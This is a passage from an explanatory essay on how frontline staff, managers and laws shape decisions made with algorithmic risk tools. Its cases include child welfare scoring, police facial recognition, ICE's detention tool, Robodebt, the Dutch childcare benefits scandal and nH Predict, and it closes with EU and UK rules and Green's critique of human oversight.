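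Eiermann and colleagues found no significant link between the score and the decision (p = 0.72), but the estimate is imprecise. It is compatible with a ten-point rise in the score cutting the odds of an investigation by more than half, or raising them by nearly 80 per cent. It also does not isolate the effect of seeing the score. If the teams had relied on the same facts as the tool, their decisions would have correlated with its scores even if nobody had opened it. The result mainly suggests that teams decided on other grounds, such as the new allegation, which the tool left out.

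The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In the first, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, one worker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team reconsidered. In the second, a team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a worker was uncomfortable with taking no further action, so the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case and proposed a joint investigation.

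Even two changes could matter. In Grimon and Mills's larger Colorado trial, much of the benefit seemed to come from a small number of the worst cases, so a tool that changes one decision in a hundred might do a lot of good if it changes the right one. In both Douglas County cases, the score prompted the team to revisit a doubt that somebody could put into words, rather than settling the matter by itself.

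The recordings date from the tool's first months, and the county has since updated it. Workers also knew about the cameras (one said the researchers were "watching us"), so they might have argued more carefully or shown more independence from the software than they would have in private. The researchers think the cameras mattered little, because staff chatted freely about their personal lives and did not know the study's questions.

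### Guessing how the tool works

Some Douglas County workers made a game of guessing the score. One guessed 8, learned that the score was 15, asked whether the family had much history, and decided to "stick with 8". Reports that arrived after 5 pm often had no score, and teams speculated about what it would have been. All the workers had received three hours of training, but some admitted that they had not read the materials or did not know which records the tool used.

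Anna Kawakami and colleagues describe similar guesswork among Allegheny's hotline staff in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), which draws on interviews and observation. Screeners formed their own theories of what raised the score, and some reran the tool with changed data. Rerunning it can be a sensible check. Suppose a screener takes one relative off a referral and the score drops from 18 to 13. She now knows whose records matter and can check that they belong to the right person, but she has also learned how to avoid the high-risk protocol.

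Allegheny's staff also described pressure to agree with the tool, which hardly appears in the Douglas County transcripts. One Douglas County team worried that a supervisor might reverse its decision to close a report "because of the score", but the county had told workers that no score required any action. In Allegheny, a high score triggers a default and a supervisor's review. The two counties differ in many other ways, but the contrast fits McLaughlin and Spiess's argument that people follow advice partly because departing from it has a downside for them.

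Operators seem more open to persuasion in interviews than in the transcripts. For *From satisficing to artificing* (2021), Snow interviewed 13 children's services practitioners in the United States and Britain about how they used, or expected to use, one of three tools. Snow classified nine as combining the tool with their own judgment, five as ignoring it and one as deferring to it, with some people in more than one group. Five of the 13 worked at sites where staff were not yet using the tool or had chosen not to, so their answers were hypothetical.

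Snow counted people as combining the two if they were willing to reconsider a decision because of the tool. That standard is easy to meet in conversation. A worker in the American county said that a score of 20 on a case she had decided to close "makes me think again a little bit", though it might not change her mind. Many of the Douglas County workers could have said the same, but they changed only two decisions.

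The one participant who deferred to the software shows why people's accounts of their own decisions need checking. She told Snow that even five warning flags would not guide her decision. But when Snow described a child with five flags whom the participant knew from earlier contact and had no worries about, she said she would investigate immediately. Snow suspects that this was caution more than faith in the software, because nobody in the study dropped a concern over a low score. One worker said she would never reverse a decision to investigate for that reason.

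Both decisions that changed in Douglas County also moved towards investigation. If operators become more worried when they see high scores but are never reassured by low ones, a tool will add visits without preventing any. However, Haim and Vaithianathan found that teams with a score sent fewer low-risk reports for investigation, at least for a while.

Some of Snow's interviewees rejected their tool because they wrongly thought it could not take account of written observations. Both AI tools in the study drew on case notes. Others had better reasons. One had visited a school to discuss a child whom the software had flagged as high risk, and learned that the child had died. She complained about out-of-date records, saw no improvement, and stopped using the tool. A colleague who had the same complaint about the same tool had joined a pilot to improve the data, and kept using it. She picked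 out children from those it flagged and gave partner organisations two weeks to gather current information on them. With so few people, we can't tell whether being consulted made the difference, but her way of using the tool did not depend on it being right.

### Police officers and machine-made suspicion

Police use live facial recognition software to compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The software alerts an operator to possible matches, and the operator has to judge within moments whether the match is correct and whether to send officers after the person. Pete Fussey, Bethan Davies and Martin Innes (2021) studied British police trials of the technology and called it "assisted" facial recognition because so much depends on what officers do with an alert.

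In the six Metropolitan Police trials in London that Fussey and Daragh Murray analysed for their 2019 report, the facial recognition software produced 42 usable alerts. Operators rejected 16 as not credible and acted on 26. Officers lost four of the 26 people in the crowd and checked the identities of the other 22. The software had matched eight of them correctly and 14 incorrectly.

Operators therefore did not accept every alert, but nearly two-thirds of the people whom officers checked had been misidentified. Operators caught at most about half of the false alerts. That estimate assumes all 16 of their rejections were correct, but nobody checked the people behind the rejected alerts, and some may have been on the watchlist. The software has changed since these trials, so the figures are poor evidence of its current accuracy. They are more useful as a warning about the operators' check,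 because comparing two faces gives an operator little information that the software lacks.

Officers can also reject a tool as a whole. Sandhu and Fussey (2020), in *The ‘uberization of policing’?*, interviewed people in British police organisations that were designing or trying out software to predict crime. Many officers were sceptical because they knew that errors and biases in police records would affect the predictions. A few were reluctant to use the software at all. Like the better explanations from Douglas County, their reason drew on knowledge of how the records came about.

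Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin found a more self-interested reason for resistance in *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), which compares a large American urban police department with a criminal court. Staff in both places worried that predictive tools would devalue their skills and let managers watch them more closely, so they ignored outputs they were supposed to use and obscured or withheld data that could have been used to track them.

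Eiermann and colleagues looked for similar resistance in Douglas County and found none. They suggest that the tool was too new, or that caseworkers have less status to defend than judges. The score also described families rather than staff, which may have helped. If a police department uses the same system to direct patrols and to monitor officers, the monitoring will probably damage the data.

Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of the organisation rather than removing it. Other fieldwork has found discretion in at least four places.

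### Changing the answers

The clearest case of discretion moving into data entry comes from a child welfare agency in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, that serves about 900 families. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) draws on eight months of fieldwork there, including attendance at 55 meetings and interviews with 20 people. Caseworkers had to complete a standard mental health assessment, known as CANS, for each foster child. The state also used the result to calculate foster parents' pay, on the reasoning that a child with greater needs takes more care.

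The formula left caseworkers no room to adjust the payment, so if foster parents said that the rate was too low, caseworkers scored the child's problems as more severe until the software produced a higher one. A supervisor called CANS "a manipulative tool". Eighteen of the 20 interviewees complained about the tool's inflexibility, and half said that new staff learned from colleagues how to get round it.

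The caseworkers had a respectable motive. They repeat the assessment every six months, so foster parents who help a child recover can lose income. Some give up the placement because they can't afford to continue, and another move may do the child lasting harm. If caseworkers could have approved a higher payment and written down why, the agency would have had a record of the problem instead of a false record of the child's health. The same scores are used to recommend what level of foster home the child needs, so changing an answer to correct the payment could distort that recommendation.

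An override log would record none of this, just as it doesn't record Virginia pretrial officers changing the answers behind a score. But the Milwaukee study can't show how far caseworkers inflated the scores, because the researchers relied on what staff told them and did not reassess the children. Heavy caseloads could also have raised the scores. Caseworkers were supposed to interview teachers and others who knew the child, but often had time only for the foster parents, who gained from a higher score.

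The same agency had a second tool that staff had little reason to manipulate. Teams used it to score a child and the caregivers on seven aspects of trauma and recovery, such as relationships and control of emotions, and to plan what to do about each. The scores did not automatically determine any payment or placement. The agency's leaders refused to combine them into a single index because they expected staff to manipulate any number that had consequences. Seventeen of the 20 interviewees liked the freedom the tool gave them, although 11 said using it required more training or added to their workload.

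This is a fair argument for separating an assessment from the decisions it triggers, but it leaves open how the state should set foster parents' pay. The state has to use some measure of need to decide who gets more money, and people will have a reason to influence whichever measure it chooses. Support also costs money. *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector* (Saxena, 2023) summarises two years of fieldwork at a child welfare agency and reports that the tool caseworkers found more useful had required significant investment from the leadership.

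### Choosing which assessment to run

An operator who can't change a score may be able to choose a different way of producing one. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023) studied an American county that uses an algorithm to ration housing. The algorithm uses county records to predict whether, in the next year, a homeless person will visit an emergency room more than four times, stay in a mental health ward, or be booked into jail. It turns these three predictions into a score from 1 to 10, which decides the waiting lists that the person can join.

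The county allows a worker who thinks the score is wrong to run an alternative assessment based on the person's own answers. If that also seems wrong, she can file a request for priority. These rules give workers broad formal power to override the score, but one worker told Kuo and colleagues that staff were "really not supposed to" run the alternative. She described filing a request for a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and had scored only 3. She had to work hard to get him services the algorithm would have denied.

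Workers had reason to distrust low scores because the algorithm relies on data about the services people use, so someone who stops using services can appear to be doing better. One worker described a person who might go to the emergency room every week for two years, then move into a tent and stop going. That person's health is probably worse, but the record shows fewer visits. An outreach worker who has seen the tent has information missing from the record, the kind that justifies an override. The error is also predictable enough that the county could train staff to look for it.

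The county also had reason to be cautious about the alternative assessment. It had dropped its old questionnaire partly because the answers could be inaccurate, and one formerly homeless participant said he had got housing because he was "a really good test taker". Housing is also scarce, with places for fewer than half of the people who need one. When a worker moves one person up the list, someone else moves down, and that person may have a less determined advocate.

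The evidence on workers' experience is thin. The study included 21 people, but only four were county workers, all from one outreach unit whose supervisor had passed on the invitation. The researchers did not count how often workers used the alternative assessment or check whether it picked people in greater need. They did show that workers may feel that using an official override right is close to misconduct. An agency could learn this by asking its staff, but not from its log, which would record only that few people had used the right.

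A worker who runs the alternative assessment changes the score first, so her decision also matches the score on record. To detect her disagreement with the original score, the county would have to keep both scores and record which came first.

### Intermediaries who filter the output

In some organisations, the people who act on a system's output never see it directly. The Dutch police use a learning algorithm to predict where and when crimes will occur, and intelligence officers explain its predictions to the managers who direct police work. Lauren Waardenburg and colleagues studied the system's introduction over 31 months in *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*.

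They describe three successive roles for the intelligence officers. At first the officers were messengers who passed on the algorithm's predictions. They then became interpreters who tried to explain the predictions, and finally curators who chose which ones to pass on and replaced some with their own judgment. The officers acquired this authority, which no manager had formally given them, because nobody could see how the algorithm reached its results and police managers wanted reasons before they sent anybody out.

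Suppose the algorithm marks ten places for extra patrols. An intelligence officer drops four that make no sense to her and explains the other six by a recent series of burglaries. Patrols go to all six, and the police record full compliance with the algorithm, even though the intelligence officer overruled it four times. She also came up with the explanation herself, since the algorithm did not link burglaries into series, so a patrol officer who trusts the advice is partly trusting her judgment.

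The filtering may have improved the advice, since intelligence officers know their area and could have removed some absurd predictions. But Selten and colleagues' experiment suggests that Dutch police trust advice more when it fits what they already believe. If intelligence officers choose predictions in the same way, they will remove the surprising ones, which are the only ones that could teach the police anything new. To find out whether filtering helps, the police would have to keep the unfiltered list and compare outcomes in the places on it with outcomes in the places the officers chose.

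The Dutch officers who supply the algorithm's data also make choices that affect it. *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021), a doctoral thesis on the same police force, has a chapter on them. Officers found recording incidents tiring and anticipated it while still on the street. Some avoided street work because of the data entry it would bring, and some departed from protocol with the data categories in mind. An incident that an officer decides not to deal with produces no data, so this discretion can affect later predictions even if nobody enters a false answer.

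### Passing the decision to a later stage

In Milwaukee, a rule also moved a hard decision from one team to another. State law requires caseworkers to complete a checklist on sex trafficking for foster children over ten. They must refer the case to a specialist team if they find three signs of possible risk or a single more serious one. The signs include unexplained money or clothes and an unwillingness to talk about an older partner.

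Many caseworkers valued the checklist as a prompt. A supervisor with 19 years' experience said staff had not thought about trafficking when she started, and 13 of the 20 interviewees said the checklist had drawn their attention to signs they would not have considered. Fifteen of the 20 also said it missed important context. One case manager worked with a teenage girl whose long-term boyfriend looked like a trafficker on the checklist. The manager thought a referral would do harm, because the specialist team would assign a new case manager and the girl would lose an adult she trusted.

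The rule shifted the decision about which of these children needed specialist help from the caseworkers to the specialists, who received a flood of referrals and knew much less about each child. A supervisor on the specialist team told Saxena and colleagues that many of the calls were unnecessary.

The break-even condition would justify many false alarms if missing a trafficked child is terrible enough, but it treats each case separately, and here the cases compete for specialists' time. When a specialist team has a fixed number of staff, each needless referral takes time from a child who needs it, and does more harm as the queue grows. The legislature could have paid for more specialists, or made the checklist compulsory and the referral optional.

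The complaints don't prove that the rule failed. The researchers did not count how many referrals were needless or how many trafficked children the team found because of the rule. Caseworkers can also be wrong about the children they know best, and they too may mistake a trafficker for a boyfriend. The interviews are much better evidence that the workload shifted than that the children were worse off.

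Similar shifts could happen at many points in a case. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), another ethnography of the Wisconsin system, traces a case from the first call onwards. A risk assessment algorithm helps the hotline decide whether to investigate, and the agency that receives the case then uses its own algorithms. An evaluation of the hotline alone could find that a tool had made decisions more consistent but miss that caseworkers were later undoing the effect.

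### Whether automation reduces discretion

Scholars of public administration have often assumed that automation takes discretion away from frontline staff. *Automation and discretion* (de Boer and Raaphorst, 2021) tested this with a survey of inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority, who visit places such as restaurants, farms and slaughterhouses. Of the 549 inspectors in the final sample, 82 used a new system called INSPECT. They entered their observations, and the system produced a verdict on whether the business had broken the rules. As under Allegheny's high-risk protocol, they needed a supervisor's permission to depart from it.

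Inspectors who worked with INSPECT felt slightly less free than those who didn't. The published correlation implies a difference of about 0.7 points on a ten-point scale, and in the researchers' full model the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.069). De Boer and Raaphorst say in one place that they found no evidence that automation curtails discretion, and in another that they did. The second reading fits their numbers better, but the effect is small for a system that inspectors need permission to disagree with.

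Inspectors with INSPECT also described themselves as stricter about rules and sanctions than other inspectors did, and as paying more attention to the views of others, such as fellow inspectors, although the second difference is less certain (p = 0.065). They reported being about as willing as other inspectors to explain the rules and consider a business's circumstances. The researchers had expected automation to make inspectors stricter, but also less attentive to others' views and less willing to explain rules or consider circumstances. Feeling less free did not explain the differences, so the system may have influenced inspectors in ways they did not experience as a loss of discretion.

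The survey is a weak test of the claim. Inspectors were not randomly assigned to use INSPECT, so those who used it may already have worked differently. The survey measured perceived discretion with a single question, which asked whether the authority's enforcement policy felt like a harness and did not mention the software. INSPECT was also new and unfinished, and the minister stopped its development a few months later because of its cost and poor management.

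More importantly, a survey of how free workers feel would miss most of what the fieldwork found. The Milwaukee caseworkers felt tightly constrained by a formula whose results they regularly changed. INSPECT's verdicts also depended on what inspectors typed in. An inspector who thought a verdict too harsh could ask her supervisor for permission to change it, or she could describe a dirty kitchen in milder terms. The survey did not measure how often inspectors softened their descriptions.

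## Inquiries, audits and legal rules on who decides

An inspector who describes a dirty kitchen in milder terms can change the software's result, but someone else, who may be a programmer, an analyst or a manager who sets a threshold, decided which descriptions count as a violation. One change to the software affects every later case. Research trials and fieldwork rarely examine these people's decisions. Court cases, official inquiries and audits sometimes do, because they can force an agency to hand over memos, training materials and old versions of the software. They usually follow a failure, so they are better evidence of how a system goes wrong than of how often it does.

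### Discretion in the design office

Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argue in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that automation moves discretion from frontline staff to the people who design the software. In one of their examples, Dutch student grants, officials once knew many of the students and judged each application individually. They gave women less than men on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that the student could pay for his own studies.

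Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject a decision the computer proposed. A 1986 law then described the assessment in such detail that clerks only had to type in the forms. Later, students entered the data themselves, and an official looked at a case only if somebody objected.

Dutch traffic fines changed in a similar way. Until 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, a camera recorded the number plate, a computer sent out a fixed fine, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

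Somebody still had to turn the law into a program, which meant choosing definitions for its vague terms. The designers of the student grant software chose one interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected it. A designer's misreading can harm everyone the rule covers, rather than only the people on one caseworker's caseload, but a single court ruling can correct it everywhere. Bovens and Zouridis also see a real gain in software because it removes a caseworker's chance to look out of the window and check who has come by car.

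In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) discuss large agencies that make thousands of routine decisions under detailed rules. They report that computers decided 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit cases in 2014 and about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Errors can spread because other agencies use the tax authority's income figures to calculate benefits. The researchers make no claims about police, social work, schools or courts, although they see some of the same trends there. They also accept that staff can sometimes control a decision through the data they enter, as the Milwaukee caseworkers did.

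Buffat (2015), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, uses the term "curtailment thesis" for the view that technology reduces frontline discretion. He contrasts it with an "enablement thesis", which holds that technology gives workers and citizens more resources. For example, a screener who can search a family's records in a minute has more grounds for an override than one who must send for a paper file. According to de Boer and Raaphorst, Buffat also criticises the curtailment literature for assuming that discretion shrinks as soon as an agency introduces the technology. Busch, in *The Role of Contextual Factors in the Influence of ICT*, studied a court and likewise found no single effect on discretion.

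Both views can be true of the same tool. In Colorado, a risk score seems to have helped teams use their discretion better, but its developers had already decided that it would predict removals from home. Goldsmith and Yang (2026) argue in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* that AI redistributes discretion among frontline staff, managers and citizens. Their paper is mainly conceptual, so it mostly describes what could happen. A language model's developer also makes some of the choices, and may publish its own rules for the model's behaviour.

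A stronger test of Bovens and Zouridis's argument is whether managers can change frontline decisions by changing the software but not the staff's formal authority.

### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) unintentionally ran this test. When ICE arrests someone for deportation, an officer often has to decide whether to detain or release the person while the case continues. Since 2012, officers have used a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment, which scores the risk that the person will flee or endanger the public. Originally, the tool could recommend detention, recommend release, or refer the case to a supervisor without a recommendation. A supervisor reviewed every recommendation and could change it.

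For *Manipulating Risk* (2020), Evans and Koulish obtained the scoring rules after years of information requests and a lawsuit. They found that ICE had adjusted the tool to match what supervisors were already doing. Training materials told supervisors to override a recommendation if it conflicted with local detention policy. ICE later changed the scores for some offences and the cut-offs between risk levels, so that people with certain characteristics moved from low to moderate risk. It also left more decisions to supervisors from the start. The researchers asked for the evidence behind the risk factors and the changes but received none.

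Government figures quoted in Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention* show that staff overrode nearly 22 per cent of the tool's decisions in its first year, but only 7.6 per cent after changes in 2014. The rate fell because the tool's decisions had moved closer to those of supervisors, so the drop doesn't show that the tool had become more accurate or that staff had learned to trust it. *The human factor*, a study of 1.4 million ICE cases from 2012 to 2016, counted 19 versions of the algorithm in that period.

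On 5 June 2017, ICE removed release from the recommendations its risk assessment tool could make. The Department of Homeland Security said this brought the tool into line with a presidential order on immigration enforcement, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. ICE also made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. The tool began recommending detention in more than nine out of ten cases, but officers could still decide to release people.

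Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions shortly before and after the change. The people ICE arrested were unlikely to have become more dangerous overnight, so a sudden change in decisions probably came from the software. The share of people released, with or without bond, fell from about 10 to about 5 per cent. Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to reverse those overrides. A new instruction to officers on the same day could have had a similar effect, but the result is still strong evidence for Bovens and Zouridis's argument.

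It is weaker evidence of automation bias. Before the change, officers rejected well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations, so they were not following the tool out of a general trust in software. Hausman suggests the officers had less independence than judges because they answered to supervisors.

Figures from New York suggest that managers also influenced decisions in other ways. From January 2013 to June 2017, ICE's New York office released people in about 16 per cent of cases and set bond in another 13 per cent, according to Newsday. From June 2017 to September 2019, it released people in fewer than 2 per cent of cases and set bond in 0.1 per cent. This fall was much steeper than the national one, although the tool had changed everywhere. The periods differ from Hausman's, but the software alone probably can't explain the gap.

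Lawyers for detained immigrants sued over what they called a "No-Release Policy". ICE denied having such a policy and said its officers judged each case individually. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*, a federal judge concluded in 2020 that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the policy existed, and ordered individual assessments. Hausman provided a declaration for the plaintiffs. Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022) reports that ICE settled in 2022 but still disputed the allegations.

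In 2025, the judge found that the office was violating the settlement. Since March 2022, it had released people in only 0.8 per cent of cases and set bond in 0.4 per cent. The settlement required officers to document their assessment of each person, but this evidently did little to change the outcomes. The judge ordered ICE to agree a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and extended the monitoring by a day for each day of non-compliance, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

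Any officer could have released someone against the tool's recommendation, but a supervisor might have reversed the decision. Immigration judges could review a detention but did not see the tool's output, and neither did the detained people or their lawyers. Managers had removed the release recommendation on purpose and could have restored it.

A government can also remove officers' discretion openly. In mid-2025, the Trump administration declared that anyone who had entered the country without inspection must be detained without bond, according to NYCLU's *Federal Appeals Court Rules Against Trump Administration’s New Mandatory Detention Policy*. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Immigration Detention Lawsuit Ends in Major Court Defeat* reports that a federal appeals court in New York rejected this interpretation of the law in April 2026, though two other appeals courts had accepted it.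 People could at least challenge this policy directly because it was public, whereas it took a lawsuit to obtain the tool's scoring rules.

### Robodebt and the missing staff checks

ICE officers at least made a decision in each case. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, removed most of the checks that staff had made before issuing a welfare debt. It used simple arithmetic, not AI.

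The welfare agency compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income from the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six months. The system would record her as earning A$500 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. She had truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but the system would calculate that the agency had overpaid her.

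Before Robodebt, staff who found a mismatch would often ask the employer for payslips. The scheme left recipients to find the evidence, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. The law based benefits on what people earned each fortnight, so an annual average could not prove a debt. In 2021, a Federal Court judge said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

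Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging income this way was not consistent with the law, but the proposal sent to ministers did not make this clear. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior managers that the scheme was producing false debts. A tribunal began setting aside debts in 2017, but the department neither appealed nor applied the tribunal's reasoning to other cases. The scheme continued until the government faced a test case in the Federal Court in 2019.

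A right to override individual debts would have helped people whose cases reached a careful officer, but it would not have been enough, because the rule itself was unlawful. Taylor needed a way to make somebody suspend the scheme, and the people with that power had reasons to keep the scheme, including the expected savings.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud, with nationality as one of the factors. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials reviewed high-scoring applications by hand, but the system did not show them the reasons for the score. An official therefore had no way to notice when the model had flagged a family partly because a parent was not Dutch.

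The model affected which families the authority investigated, but it had little to do with what happened next. The authority interpreted the law as requiring parents to repay the whole benefit if they could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. This rule turned small mistakes into ruinous debts. A family that had received €10,000 but couldn't document €200 of its own contribution might owe all €10,000.

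A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The inquiry also criticised ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. In 2017, an internal lawyer, Sandra Palmen, had advised the authority to compensate parents in one group of cases, but it did not follow her advice. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing interpretation until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed the authority to reduce the amount parents had to repay.

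For years, the authority therefore had more discretion than it used. The scandal is a poor example of software taking over from people, because officials and judges themselves had upheld the harshest rule. Explaining each score better might have exposed the discrimination sooner, but it would not have made the debts proportionate.

### nH Predict and the reported one per cent target

In the United States, a dispute over the nH Predict tool concerns whether staff could in practice use the discretion they formally had. A subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, uses the tool to estimate from similar patients' records how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Many of the patients have Medicare Advantage, a privately run version of the public health insurance for older people.

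Citing internal documents and interviews with former employees, the health news site STAT reported in November 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the tool's prediction and later narrowed the target to 1 per cent. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across a caseload, staff would have to offset an extra day for one patient by shortening other stays. UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only as a guide and bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the patient's insurance plan.

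The families of two deceased patients filed a class action in Minnesota the same month. They allege that the insurer used the tool to overrule doctors and that 90 per cent of its denials were wrong. That figure comes from denials reversed on appeal. Very few patients appeal, and those who do may have unusually strong cases, so the figure is weak evidence about the other denials.

In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. A US Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that the insurer's denial rate for this type of care had risen from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. These figures cover denials in general and don't show that nH Predict caused the rise.

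If STAT's account is right, a care coordinator could see that a patient still couldn't climb the stairs at home, but the coordinator had to protect her own performance figures. The treating doctor could recommend a longer stay but not make the insurer pay for it. The patient could appeal, but only while ill and facing a large bill. The managers could have dropped the target without changing the software.

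### What European and British law requires

ICE officers were formally free to depart from their tool's recommendations, and UnitedHealth says that nH Predict was only a guide. A law that merely required a person to make the final decision would therefore have changed little in either case. European and British rules increasingly require more than that.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions authorised by national law. An organisation could try to avoid the rule by having somebody click "accept" on every case. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes guidance from European regulators that human involvement must be more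 than "a token gesture".

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, both companies might avoid responsibility under Article 22, because the agency would not have made a decision and the bank had not calculated the score.

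By this reasoning, a risk score could count as a decision if an agency's staff nearly always follow it. The court did not say how often staff would have to follow a score for this to apply. Green reports that some official guidance also treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is solely automated. This gives override rates too much legal weight, because frequent agreement alone doesn't show that staff are rubber-stamping.

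The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to predict or evaluate something about a person. The Act permits solely automated decisions in more situations than before, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. People affected by a solely automated decision must be able to contest it and have a person review it. The test of meaningful involvement therefore often determines which safeguards apply, rather than whether the organisation may automate the decision.

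Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, a category that includes many used in public benefits, policing and migration. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For some uses of facial recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities.

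Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deploying organisation to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An insurer that punished staff for departing from a prediction would struggle to show that they had real authority. No court has tested this reading, because the duties don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

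### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green cites research showing that automation bias persists even after people have been trained and explicitly told to check a system. He reviewed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other official texts on human oversight of government algorithms, including documents on the Allegheny tool, and found three approaches.

| Approach | Documents | Green's main objection |
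|---|---|---|
| Restrict solely automated decisions | 20 | Token human involvement is enough to avoid the restriction |
| Preserve the operator's discretion | 14 | Operators often override the wrong cases |
| Require meaningful human involvement | 7 | The documents don't define it, and its usual ingredients don't reliably improve decisions |

Green argues that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to find the algorithms' mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. He adds that explanations can make people trust incorrect advice, and that a risk score can lead judges to give risk more weight than other considerations without realising it.

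He finds a similar contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against errors in the score. It also upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to show judges a score that must not change any.

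Green argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it makes a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt. It also shifts blame from the people who build and adopt the tool to the people who use it. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, although its leaders had chosen to use the system and the chief himself had said it was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

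The detective may still have deserved some blame, and Green accepts that the investigation could have been more thorough. But if an agency punishes only the detective, the next detective will get the same unreliable matches. Green thinks even good oversight could not justify some uses of facial recognition, because accurate surveillance can also violate people's rights.

### Replies to Green and his alternative

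Green's claim that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms is too broad. Much of his evidence comes from experiments in which participants had no information beyond what the algorithm used, or from courts, where judges often made poor use of the information they had. He acknowledges that Allegheny's screeners overrode many wrong scores. In the later Colorado trial, there were fewer injuries when teams could see a score and were free to disregard it. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that an agency shouldn't assume its staff will catch errors.

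Another reply is that people do more than check predictions. A person can listen to an objection, accept a payslip as evidence or decide that a rule would be unjust in a particular case. The Robodebt scheme needed more of this. Green answers that a right to human review after a decision puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom don't know about the right or can't afford to use it. This is a good argument for holding the review before the decision takes effect, but not for abandoning human review.

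Green also says that if an algorithm leaves out something essential to the decision, the agency should change the algorithm or stop using it. Taken literally, this would rule out any risk score at a child-abuse hotline, because a caller can always mention something that no database contains. But his full proposal allows an algorithm to assist a human where the decision needs a lot of discretion, the algorithm is trustworthy and rigorous research shows a benefit.

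Under this proposal, an agency would have to justify the system before using it. It would first ask whether the use is acceptable, how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It would then test whether people make better decisions with the algorithm, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. The agency would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the system. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires the city council's approval for surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the system.

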